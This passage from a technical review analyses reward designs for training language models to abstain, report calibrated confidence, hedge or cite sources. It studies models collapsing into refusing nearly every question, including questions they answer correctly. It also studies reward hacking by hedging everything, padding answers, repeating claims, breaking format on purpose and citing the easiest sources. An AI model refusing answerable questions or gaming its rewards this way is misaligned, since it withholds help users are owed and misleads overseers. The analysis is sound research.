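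He et al. trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, 9 points below the highest target. When told not to abstain, the larger model got 64.1% of all questions right, compared with 64.0% after ordinary right-or-wrong training, so learning to abstain did not reduce its ability to answer.

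The averages hide a weakness on the kind of question that factuality rewards are meant for. On competition mathematics, the larger model met its targets. On SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short by 37 points on average, the same as after ordinary training. It abstained more, which improved its score from −0.31 to −0.13, but a model whose answers were right 8% of the time, no matter which questions it chose to answer, would miss the targets by about as much. The extra abstentions therefore did little to separate facts it knew from facts it didn't. He et al. suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model with fewer correct answers to separate from wrong ones. A model also can't check a date it only half remembers the way it can check a calculation.

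### Who should set the penalty

Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that harm depends on the question, the application and the user. An invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a wrong load limit for an elevator. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, the latter of which would require 99% confidence to answer. In practice, they recommend choosing the penalty by trial, based on the rates of errors and abstentions on development data.

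Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for benchmark designers to work out how harmful errors really are. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them, since everyone can then agree on the grading. This works for an exam, but in conversation people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as the 2026 article acknowledges, so the developer's default threshold applies to most users. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour rank a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but that ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

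With a stated target, a hospital or a search company could choose its own default without retraining the model. But the same penalty still applies to every error, so a birthday that is off by a day is penalized as heavily as one in the wrong season. The three outcomes also leave no clear place for an answer such as "sometime in autumn", which is less precise than the user asked for but may be the best the model can do.

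## Training that ends in refusing every question

The answering threshold describes what a rational agent should do under given rewards, but a model in training doesn't compare expected rewards. Each update makes higher-scoring responses more likely, and it also changes how the model treats other questions because all questions share the same parameters. In the tests on medical exam questions, Granite stopped answering altogether at a threshold of 0.65, and a later section describes a similar collapse in a retrained KnowRL model. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even on questions that the model almost always gets right.

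### One factor that weakens both forces

Suppose every response starts with a choice between answering and refusing, and the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). The number v is a score that the model computes from the question. At v = 2, it answers 88% of the time. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and a refusal 0. If the answer is right with probability q, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average, and the expected reward is σ(v) · m. Training then changes v in proportion to

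σ′(v) · [ m − β · (v − v₀) ], where σ′(v) = σ(v) · (1 − σ(v))

The term m comes from the reward, and the other term comes from the KL penalty, which pulls v back toward v₀, the starting model's score. The factor σ′(v) multiplies both. It peaks at 0.25 when the model is undecided and is close to zero when it almost always makes the same choice.

The table is for an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time. The penalty λ is 4.5, so the answering threshold is 0.82 and the model should answer. Here m is 0.45, the starting score is 2, and β is 0.01.

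| Score v | Probability of answering | Reward's push toward answering | KL penalty's pull toward the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.0050 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0030 | 0.00047 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

If something drives the score down to −10, both forces still point toward answering, but they are too weak to bring the model back in any ordinary training run. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this drift, but its pull weakens. The distance from the start grows from 2 to 12 between the second and last rows, while σ′(v) shrinks much faster. The total penalty for going from answering 88% of the time to never answering is also small, at β · log(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question.

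The usual KL penalty averages over responses from the model in training, so it stays finite even after that model stops producing answers. Reversing the direction of the divergence, so that the penalty averages over the starting model's responses, would make it grow without limit as answers disappeared and would keep the answer rate from falling much below β.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

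On its own, the easy question would never reach a score of −10, because the reward pushes its score up. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate score for every question ends up answering the right ones when β is small. In the class of models they analyse, a collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a bounded readout. The model turns a confidence signal between 0 and 1 into the score v with the same scale and the same offset for all questions.
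- Refusing is a discrete action that the model samples during training.

Suppose half of the questions are easy, as above, and the model gets only 20% of the other half right. Answering a hard question earns −3.4 on average, so answering everything earns −1.48 per question. Lowering the offset stops these losses fastest, but it lowers the score of every question, including the easy ones. The model could instead increase the scale until easy and hard questions have very different scores, but that takes longer, and σ′(v) is nearly zero by then. If the signal were unbounded, the questions the model is most sure of would keep a positive score, and the model would recover sooner.

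The average reward rises quickly and then flattens, as in a successful run. It starts at about −1.30 (88% of −1.48) and climbs toward 0 as the model stops answering. When refusals dominate, σ(v) is roughly eᵛ and the offset falls at a rate proportional to eᵛ, so the answer probability and the remaining loss both shrink roughly like 1/t, where t is training time. A policy that answered only the easy half would do better, averaging +0.23. Logging the answer rate on questions the model knows would expose the problem.

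The first condition is easy to meet on difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. At its launch in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero.

### How normalization erases the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem. Take a group of eight responses to one question, with one answer and seven refusals. If the answer earns r, the mean reward is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r| · √7/8. The answer's advantage is therefore

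(r − r/8) / (|r| · √7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.65

The size of r cancels out, so a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Averaged over many such groups, the update favours answering when the chance of being right is above one half.

With a penalty of 9, for example, the threshold should be 0.90. If the model is right 70% of the time on a question, the average advantage of answering is 0.7 · 2.65 − 0.3 · 2.65, or +1.06, so training encourages an answer that loses two points on average. Without the division, the average advantage is −1.75 and training discourages the answer.

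This happens only when the model gives fewer than about one answer per group. When answers are more common, the division distorts the size of the update but mostly keeps its direction. On a question the model has a 0.5 to 0.9 chance of answering correctly, the two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly one over the group size. The group size, not the penalty, then determines how often the model answers.

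Che and colleagues tested this by training only a four-parameter head that chose whether to answer or refuse, using real questions whose answers had been graded in advance. When answers were rare, the update was the same at every penalty they tried. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 moved the point where the penalty stops affecting the update by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

Refusals also leave the model with little to learn from. When the model answers only 0.1% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals, and every advantage in them is zero. Some training systems discard these groups and sample again, but this doesn't prevent the collapse, because the average gradient per sampled response stays the same.

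### Known questions that the model stopped answering

For the main test, Che and colleagues trained all 1.5 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalization could not cause a collapse. Of the training questions, 80% were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be either one for answering or one for refusing, so they could measure the exact probability that it would answer.

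For 500 other questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, from 1.000 at the start, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. This happened in all three repeated runs. When forced to answer anyway, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

A control run shows that the refusals came from the reward on the hard questions. It used the same questions and KL penalty, but that reward no longer affected the model, and the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. The forces on the collapsed model also vanished, as predicted. At the end of training, the reward's gradient was zero in the collapsed model and 108 in the control.

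A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. This is consistent with the theory, in which the model slowly learns which questions are worth answering and recovers very late. After the recovery, its average answer probability on the known questions was still only 0.65. A run stopped before the recovery would have produced a model that refused nearly everything.

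The experiments used a training mix deliberately chosen to meet the conditions for collapse, models from one family, and questions with short answers. The forced first token also differs from ordinary use, where a model can refuse in many ways and at any point. The proof doesn't cover an ordinary Transformer, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer.

Collapse can also happen without a forced token. In the math runs of *Honesty Is a Race*, the model could write "I don't know" in place of its answer. At four times the break-even penalty, it stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering everything lost points at first, but within 40 steps the model became accurate enough for answering to gain points, and it kept answering. Collapse therefore requires answering to lose points for long enough that refusals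 take over.

### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL's ternary reward cut errors without leading the model to refuse every question. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this is compatible with their theory. First, the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, so the threshold was already one half and normalization could not change it. Second, the training questions may not have met the theory's first condition. With retrieved pages, Llama got about half of the CRAG questions right before training, so answering every question would have earned about the same reward as refusing every question.

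*TruthRL* also offers evidence that its models learned to refuse selectively. During training, the share of refusals rose in groups with only wrong answers and refusals, and fell in groups with at least one correct answer. If a model's offset had dropped for all questions, refusals would have risen in both. Still, the results varied between models. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 68.5% of questions on average after training, and on 91% of the MuSiQue questions.

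A model can also learn to refuse every question when the penalty is 1. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used the same reward to train Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon refused everything. With 128 or 256, its accuracy dropped early on but it didn't collapse completely. They call this collapse the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups of sampled answers that affect how often the model refuses contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusing always has the higher advantage.

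### Rewards that follow the model's knowledge

KARL addresses this by changing the reward for refusing according to the group of responses to a question. If at least one response is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable and gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong answer or a refusal. If none is correct, a refusal earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. KARL updates the label as the model improves, whereas TruthRL's variant labelled questions in advance.

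Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and the other half use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which gives refusals no advantage over errors. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table gives percentages on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: refused | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: refused |
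|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

Models trained with KARL answer more questions than those trained with the ternary reward, but also make more errors. About 60% of the additional answers were correct for Llama and about 43% for Qwen. If a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a correct one adds, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 against 23.4) and lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). It scores higher for both models on the three other question sets.

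The reward's formula explains the extra errors. In a group of eight with seven answers and one refusal, the refusal scores above average only if all seven answers are wrong. Refusing therefore has a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of being right is below about 20%, so KARL encourages many guesses that the ternary reward discourages. When only one of the eight responses is an answer, the threshold rises to 50%.

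Both stages are necessary. Llama refused 50% of questions and got only 36.0% right when it was trained with the new reward from the start. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped sampling refusals, so the second stage had none to reinforce and the model never refused again.

*Honesty Is a Race* tests a similar schedule on logic problems. The model can either make an unproved claim, which always earns a small reward, or risk a derivation that a program checks. When trained with the final, less generous reward from the start, the model chose derivations on 20% to 47% of problems. When a first phase rewarded only valid derivations, the share stayed at or above 67% in all three runs and ended near 80%. The first phase raised the model's success rate, so derivations were worth attempting by the time the reward changed.

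### An adaptive reward for search agents

Training pushes a model toward refusing even more strongly when the model has to search before it answers, because a search takes several steps and a refusal takes one. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia for answers to multi-step questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model got 49.3% right when refusing earned no reward, but with a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of the time and got nothing right.

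The answering threshold in that run was only 0.05, so a model that could reach 49.3% accuracy would have earned more reward by answering, and the reward lost on wrong answers doesn't explain the collapse. Refusals probably took over before the model had learned to search well. In a group with only wrong answers and refusals, dividing by the standard deviation also makes a credit of 0.05 push the model toward refusing as strongly as a credit of 0.9. When the model was first trained to search on 5,000 examples from a stronger model, it refused only 24% of questions, even with a credit of 0.2.

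The paper's method, AWA-RL, uses the question-by-question credit described in the previous section, with the "courage" factor γ as an exponent:

credit for refusing = 1 − pᵞ − penalty

Here p is the model's earlier success rate on the question, with a minimum of 0.05. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2, the best setting, moves the break-even point from 0.5 to about 0.25.

The penalty depends on how many responses in the batch are refusals. Suppose the estimates imply that 20% should be refusals, but 60% are. On a question with p = 0.5, the credit for refusing falls from 0.13 to −0.44, which makes refusing worse than answering wrongly. If the model refuses less than expected, the credit rises. The correction has to act before the model refuses every question, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward.

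The method worked best after the initial lessons in searching. The table shows percentages averaged over three question sets.

| Credit for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 15.7 points and correct answers by 2.3 points. The fixed credit reduced wrong answers by about as much, but it reduced correct answers by 6.4 points. These results come from one model, and γ needs tuning for each dataset and starting model.

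### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold after training, and the deployed system withholds answers whose confidence falls below it.

The reward needs to make honest reports pay. The Brier rule charges (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the average charge is

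(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest at c = q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The push on c is 2(q − c), without the factor σ′(v), so it stays strong until the report is accurate.

The Brier rule has a flaw if used alone. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so pays 0.21 on average. If it gave an answer it knew to be wrong and reported a confidence of 0, it would pay nothing. The reward therefore needs a bonus for correctness:

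r = α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

With honest reports, this reward averages 1 + (α − 1)q + q². For any α above 1, the average rises with q even at q = 0, so a better answer always earns a higher reward. At α = 1, the average has zero slope at q = 0, so small improvements barely raise the reward of a model that is nearly always wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already trained models with α = 1. It proves that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. It also shows that not every proper rule works. The penalty under the logarithmic rule is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.5 then averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

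Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs of text, after some or all of the relevant paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the examples. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last three columns show averages across six other datasets.

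| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy, other data (%) | Calibration error, other data | Ranking, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier rule | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

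The combined reward made confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, but its ranking was worse on other data, and using it doubles the number of models to run.

Che and colleagues used α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. With a threshold of 0.82, the share of well-known questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered rose from 47% before training to between 78% and 81% afterward. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, but the correctness bonus might have produced that gain without the confidence report. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an answer rate of 98% and an accuracy of 94%.

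The confidence in these runs came from a small linear layer applied to the model's internal state, so the runs don't show that a model can state its confidence in words. Damani and colleagues' models do state it, but their error of 0.21 on other datasets is large for a system that depends on a threshold of 0.82. The reward also has to change with confidence over the whole range. When Che and colleagues ran a simulation with the Brier score held constant for confidence below the deployment threshold, the learned confidence on questions the model should have declined settled right at the threshold.

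## Confidence attached to single claims

A model asked about the little-known lawyer may be able to give his profession and best-known case correctly but only guess at his law school. If it refuses the whole question, the user loses the correct information too. *Only Say What You Know* took models trained to refuse whole questions and tested them on prompts that call for long answers. The average F1 of Qwen3-8B fell from 65.6 to 30.2, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 24.2. A refusal scores zero on F1, which overstates the loss for users who prefer no answer to a wrong one. But about 60% of the claims in answers from the models without this training were supported, and a refusal withholds those too.

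In a long answer, a model can abstain on individual claims by leaving them out, softening them with a phrase such as "may have", or stating them with a confidence attached.

### A fixed cost for every claim

CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, has the model reason about the question and then list the claims it could make, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops claims below 0.8. The model then writes the answer from the remaining claims and prints the confidence next to each one.

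Training starts by teaching the model the format. The model imitates about 3,000 worked examples, and then a round of GRPO rewards it for claim lists that address the question, can be checked, and match the reasoning before them.

The next stage trains calibration with preference pairs. The model samples four lists of claims per prompt, and the list whose confidences match VeriScore's verdicts worst, by Brier score, becomes the rejected response. Llama-3.3-70B creates the preferred response by rewriting only that list's confidences and the reasons for them. Supported claims get a confidence above 0.8, undecided ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones nearly 0. Because the claims stay the same, DPO on these pairs mainly changes the confidences.

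Only then does GRPO train the model to make more true claims, with the reward

r = Σₖ (zₖ − ε)

Here zₖ is 1 if VeriScore finds support for claim k and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. A list that breaks the format or fails the checks from the first stage gets −1. If a claim has a probability p of being true and the verifier makes no mistakes, including it adds on average

p · (1 − ε) + (1 − p) · (−ε) = p − ε

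Omitting a claim adds 0 to the reward, so including it raises the expected reward when p > ε. The same threshold applies to deciding whether to answer a whole question. The rest of the answer doesn't affect the decision, whereas under factual precision a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to pass than the answer's average claim.

| Reward | Answer A (14 of 20 true) | Answer B (3 of 3) | Answer C (20 of 20, mostly off topic) |
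|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| ε = 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| ε = 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Answers A and B tie at ε = 0.65, just above the 0.6 used in the main runs. Answer C wins at every setting unless the relevance check rejects it.

The update skips the tokens that hold the confidences and the reasons for them. Without this mask, a list with many supported claims would score above its group's average, and GRPO would reinforce every confidence in it, including a 0.95 on a false claim.

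### What the per-claim reward still allows

At ε = 0.5, an obvious claim with a 99% chance of being true adds 0.49 to the reward on average, and an informative one with a 70% chance adds 0.20. Including both raises the total, but answers have a limited length, so training favours answers that fill the space with safer claims.

The same arithmetic favours vague wording. A worked example in CURE's prompts, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, assigns confidence 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. At ε = 0.6, the average reward is −0.20 for the exact claim and 0.35 for the vague one. The vague claim is honest if the number is in doubt, but the reward also favours it when the model could have recalled the number with a little more reasoning.

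The per-claim penalty ε doesn't deter filler either, because a true claim about immigration law earns 1 − ε like any other true claim. At ε = 0.5, adding 20 of them to answer A raises its reward from 4 to 14, provided that the answer still passes the relevance check, which gives a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. With such a penalty, filler lowers the reward only if truth alone earns no credit, as in the clinical score of Baichuan-M3.

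The policy also writes the claim list, so it can earn reward twice for one fact by repeating it. A sample list in another of the prompts includes the same claim about battery life, 300 to 500 charge cycles, twice, with both entries labelled correct.

A policy could also exploit the flat −1 reward for an invalid list. At ε = 0.6, a valid list with 8 true claims out of 20 earns −4, so on a subject the model knows badly, it can score higher by breaking the format than by attempting a full list. The evaluation would mostly hide this behavior, because it regenerates malformed outputs up to three times and then discards the prompt.

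### Where CURE's gains come from

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the test sets. Ranking is again the chance that a true claim gets higher confidence than a false one. For the untrained model, the confidence comes from the probabilities of the words it wrote.

| Training | Precision, LongFact | Precision, biographies | Ranking, LongFact | Ranking, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
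| None | 74.5 | 45.7 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Three-part reward | 79.4 | 47.1 | – | – |
| CURE, after the format stage | 83.7 | 49.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| CURE, after calibration | 89.8 | 64.7 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CURE, after the per-claim reward | 90.2 | 65.9 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Calibration raised precision on biographies by 15.5 points, and the per-claim reward added another 1.2. On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, the gains were 4.4 and 1.9 points. Because the calibration pairs don't change the claims, most of the improvement probably comes from the 0.8 confidence cut-off, which removes more false claims when the confidences are better calibrated. Even then, the stated confidences were no better than the untrained model's word probabilities at ranking biography claims.

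CURE's lead over the three-part reward is less certain than it looks, because the verifier received CURE's own claim lists, while VeriScore had to extract claims from the other models' answers. The figures for the three-part reward also come from its original paper, not from a new run. In a separate test against lists of reference facts, CURE had higher precision and recall at every workable setting, which suggests that its precision did not rise merely because it said less. The best trade-off came at ε = 0.6. At ε = 1, a true claim earns nothing and a false one loses a point, so the best list is an empty one, and recall dropped.

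*Think Through Uncertainty* also tested whether one reward could train truth and calibration together, by adding a Brier term for each claim:

r = Σₖ (zₖ + 1 − (zₖ − pₖ)² − ε)

where pₖ is the stated confidence. Precision on FactBench reached 83.9, against 84.4 for the staged method, but ranking got only to 0.62, against 0.67. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. The paper gives two reasons. True claims came to outnumber false ones, so high confidence was nearly always right, and the differences between sampled lists depended mostly on their claims, which drowned out the signal about confidence.

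In this formula, the penalty ε also fails to discourage false claims when it is below 1. With honest confidences, a claim that is true with probability q receives an average reward of 1 + q² − ε, which is then always positive. At ε = 0.6, for example, a false claim to which the model assigns confidence 0 still receives 0.4.

CURE's calibration is limited by the accuracy of the verdicts it is trained on. The prompt for correcting confidences includes an example in which two textbook facts, the directions lithium ions move as a battery charges and discharges, are labeled "incorrect". The corrected text lowers their confidences to 0.1 and 0.05 and gives a reason: "I personally find the charging and discharging directions easy to confuse". A model trained on such pairs learns to predict the verifier's verdicts and to invent doubts that fit those predictions.

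### Marking the reasoning before writing the answer

*Only Say What You Know* replaces the reward with supervised training. Its method, Calibration-Aware Generation (CAG), starts from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. VeriScore checks the claims in each step, and the step is labeled "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold τ and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, with instructions to "downweight, soften, or omit" whatever depends on unreliable steps and to add nothing new. The model learns to write both the labels and the cautious answer, so it needs no verifier after training. Smaller models get another round of training, in which a larger CAG model corrects their word probabilities on answers they sampled themselves.

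The paper justifies the threshold τ by weighing the gain from stating a true step against the loss from stating a false one, which gives the same kind of rule as CURE's. In practice, τ applies to the share of a step's claims that are supported, not to a probability, and the best values were 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, a step with two supported claims out of five counts as reliable, and GPT-5 has to treat it as "fully correct and authoritative", so the three unsupported claims can enter the answer without a hedge.

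The comparison with the two rewards covers five test sets. The table shows average precision and recall at K.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision | Qwen3-8B: recall | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Llama-3.1-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Three-part reward with VeriScore | 60.3 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| CAG | 70.8 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 |
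| CAG with the extra round | 69.7 | 76.8 | – | – |

CAG raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points, while neither reward raised it by more than 2.5. CAG lowered recall somewhat, but its F1 was still the highest on all five models. The test favours CAG in one respect, because GPT-5 wrote its training answers and also ran the verifier that scored the results.

Training Qwen3-14B on both the rewritten answers and the labels improved average F1 more than training on either alone. F1 was 67.5 before training, 69.7 with the rewritten answers but no labels, 68.0 with the labels and the original answers, and 73.1 with both. The labels also affect the length of the model's answers. Switching steps from unreliable to reliable made answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

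CAG's answers were 56% to 63% shorter than those of the untrained Qwen3 models, but recall for Qwen3-14B fell only from 79.9 to 78.8. Much of the missing text may have been padding or error. However, recall at K doesn't count supported claims beyond the first K, so CAG could also have dropped useful facts from the longest answers without lowering the score.

### Hedging to avoid the penalty

Softening a doubtful claim keeps information that omitting it would lose. It can also let a policy game the reward, depending on how the verifier treats hedged claims such as "he may have studied in Paris". The table applies CURE's reward at ε = 0.5 to answer A.

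| Verifier's treatment of a hedged claim | No claims hedged | The 6 false claims hedged | All 20 claims hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks it as if it had no hedge | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Skips it | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Accepts it, since almost anything "may" be so | 4 | 10 | 10 |

A verifier that ignores hedges penalizes an honest "may have" as heavily as a confident error, so the model has no reason to learn to hedge. One that accepts every hedged claim rewards hedging everything. Skipping hedged claims gives the best incentive of the three, because hedging then raises the reward only for claims with a probability below ε. VeriScore, which leaves out hypotheticals, probably skips many hedged claims. But skipping also lets the model invent hedged details without penalty, and under plain precision, a policy could hedge all but its surest claim and score 1.00. CURE's verifiability check limits this, since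 a list gets −1 unless more than 70% of its claims are verifiable.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, treats hedging as reward hacking. Its judge counts a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite statement. The reward also shrinks with each phrase such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B" beyond a quota:

R × exp(−c · max(0, n − n₀))

Here n is the number of such phrases, n₀ is the quota, which depends on the length of the description, and c sets how steeply the reward falls. If c were 0.1, for example, five phrases over the quota would cut the reward to about 61%. A quota suits image descriptions because the image usually shows whether a claim is true. For a biography of an obscure person, it would penalize a model for accurately expressing its uncertainty.

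How much hedging grows during factuality training is largely unmeasured. CURE and CAG don't report counts of hedging phrases before and after training. The closest figure suggests less hedging, since joint training in CURE pushed nearly all confidences above 0.9. Models hedge little by default, according to the review of earlier work in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which also describes a fine-tuning method that made hedges match the model's uncertainty better. The exploit follows from the formulas, but whether policies find it is unknown. Counting hedging phrases at each checkpoint could answer this.

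### What a stated confidence measures

Attaching a number to each claim avoids the ambiguity of "may have", provided the number tracks truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then later saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On the ranking scale, where 0.5 is chance, the gap between the two averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Confidence computed from the model's word probabilities showed almost no gap.

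A model that bases its choice on its confidence would produce some gap even if that confidence were only a noisy estimate of truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the word probabilities could explain. In the four models that answer without reasoning first, what remained typically still predicted the choice (0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This separation depends on word probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer, which is less clear for reasoning models.

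For claim lists, this suggests that a cut-off at 0.8 partly selects the claims a model will commit to, whether or not they are true. These models had no training like CURE's, which ties confidence to verdicts, and such training can help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. They keep the whole solution and highlight its doubtful claims, because deleting a step would break the argument.

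The training data had a verdict only on the final answer, so the claim confidences had to be combined into one number. Multiplying them hides overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% give 11%, which looks reasonable for a wrong solution even though the confidence in each step is too high. Taking the lowest confidence instead forces the model to identify its weakest step. The score for ranking claims rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with the product and to 0.79 with the minimum. A version that rated whole answers also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions, from 0.56 to 0.70, although it answered only about 6% of them correctly.

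Readers benefit only if hedges fall mostly on errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied people working with an AI system that hedged some of its statements. When hedges appeared on all the incorrect statements and no others, acceptance of incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the system chose what to hedge based on its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct statements. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points for the errors it hedged and by 18 points for correct statements, but neither change was statistically significant.

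## Rewards for citing sources

Unlike a hedge, a citation lets readers check a claim. A model that searches before it answers can attach a source to each claim, and a reward can then depend on whether the source supports the claim rather than on whether the claim is true. Support is easier to check automatically, because the answer supplies the evidence and the judge only has to compare two short texts. In the test by Min and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT's verdicts were much closer to the human ones when it was given Wikipedia passages.

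The easier check also creates a new way to game the reward, because the policy chooses both the claim and the evidence. A verifier such as VeriScore finds its own evidence. Under a citation reward, the policy can raise its score by citing the sources that are easiest to match to a claim, or by writing only what the cited pages already state.

Rewards for citing sources are older than claim-level rewards. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) answered questions with a text browser and learned from people's comparisons of answers that came with references. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with verbatim quotations, and people judged whether the quotations supported them. Automatic scores later replaced some of these human judgments. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method that had a GPT model write answers with citations, scored them with fine-grained rewards and kept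 the best ones as training data. Later methods used such scores in reinforcement learning itself, to check whether a reference exists, whether it is the intended one, or whether it supports the claim.

### Rewarding references that exist

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student course project at Stanford University, trained Llama-3.1-8B to cite real papers from memory, without a search engine. A program looks up each reference in two scholarly databases and accepts it if the title, authors and year match a record closely enough. If an answer has N references, of which V are real and F are fabricated, the reward is

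R = (V − 2F) / N − 0.1 · u, or R = −1 if N = 0

where u is the share of sentences without a citation. Fabricated references count double, and the −1 is meant to stop the model from avoiding the penalty by citing nothing.

After 750 training steps, the share of fabricated references in answers to 40 medical questions, with four answers to each, had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while the number of references per answer barely changed. Further training made the results slightly worse, and even the 76.7% rate was too high for readers to rely on the references.

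Even with the −1, an answer with no references can score higher than one with references. If each reference is real with probability p, the first term averages 3p − 2, which is above −1 only when p is more than one third. The average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so an answer with no references would have scored above average both times. The model still wrote more than seven references per answer, probably because it seldom sampled an answer without any.

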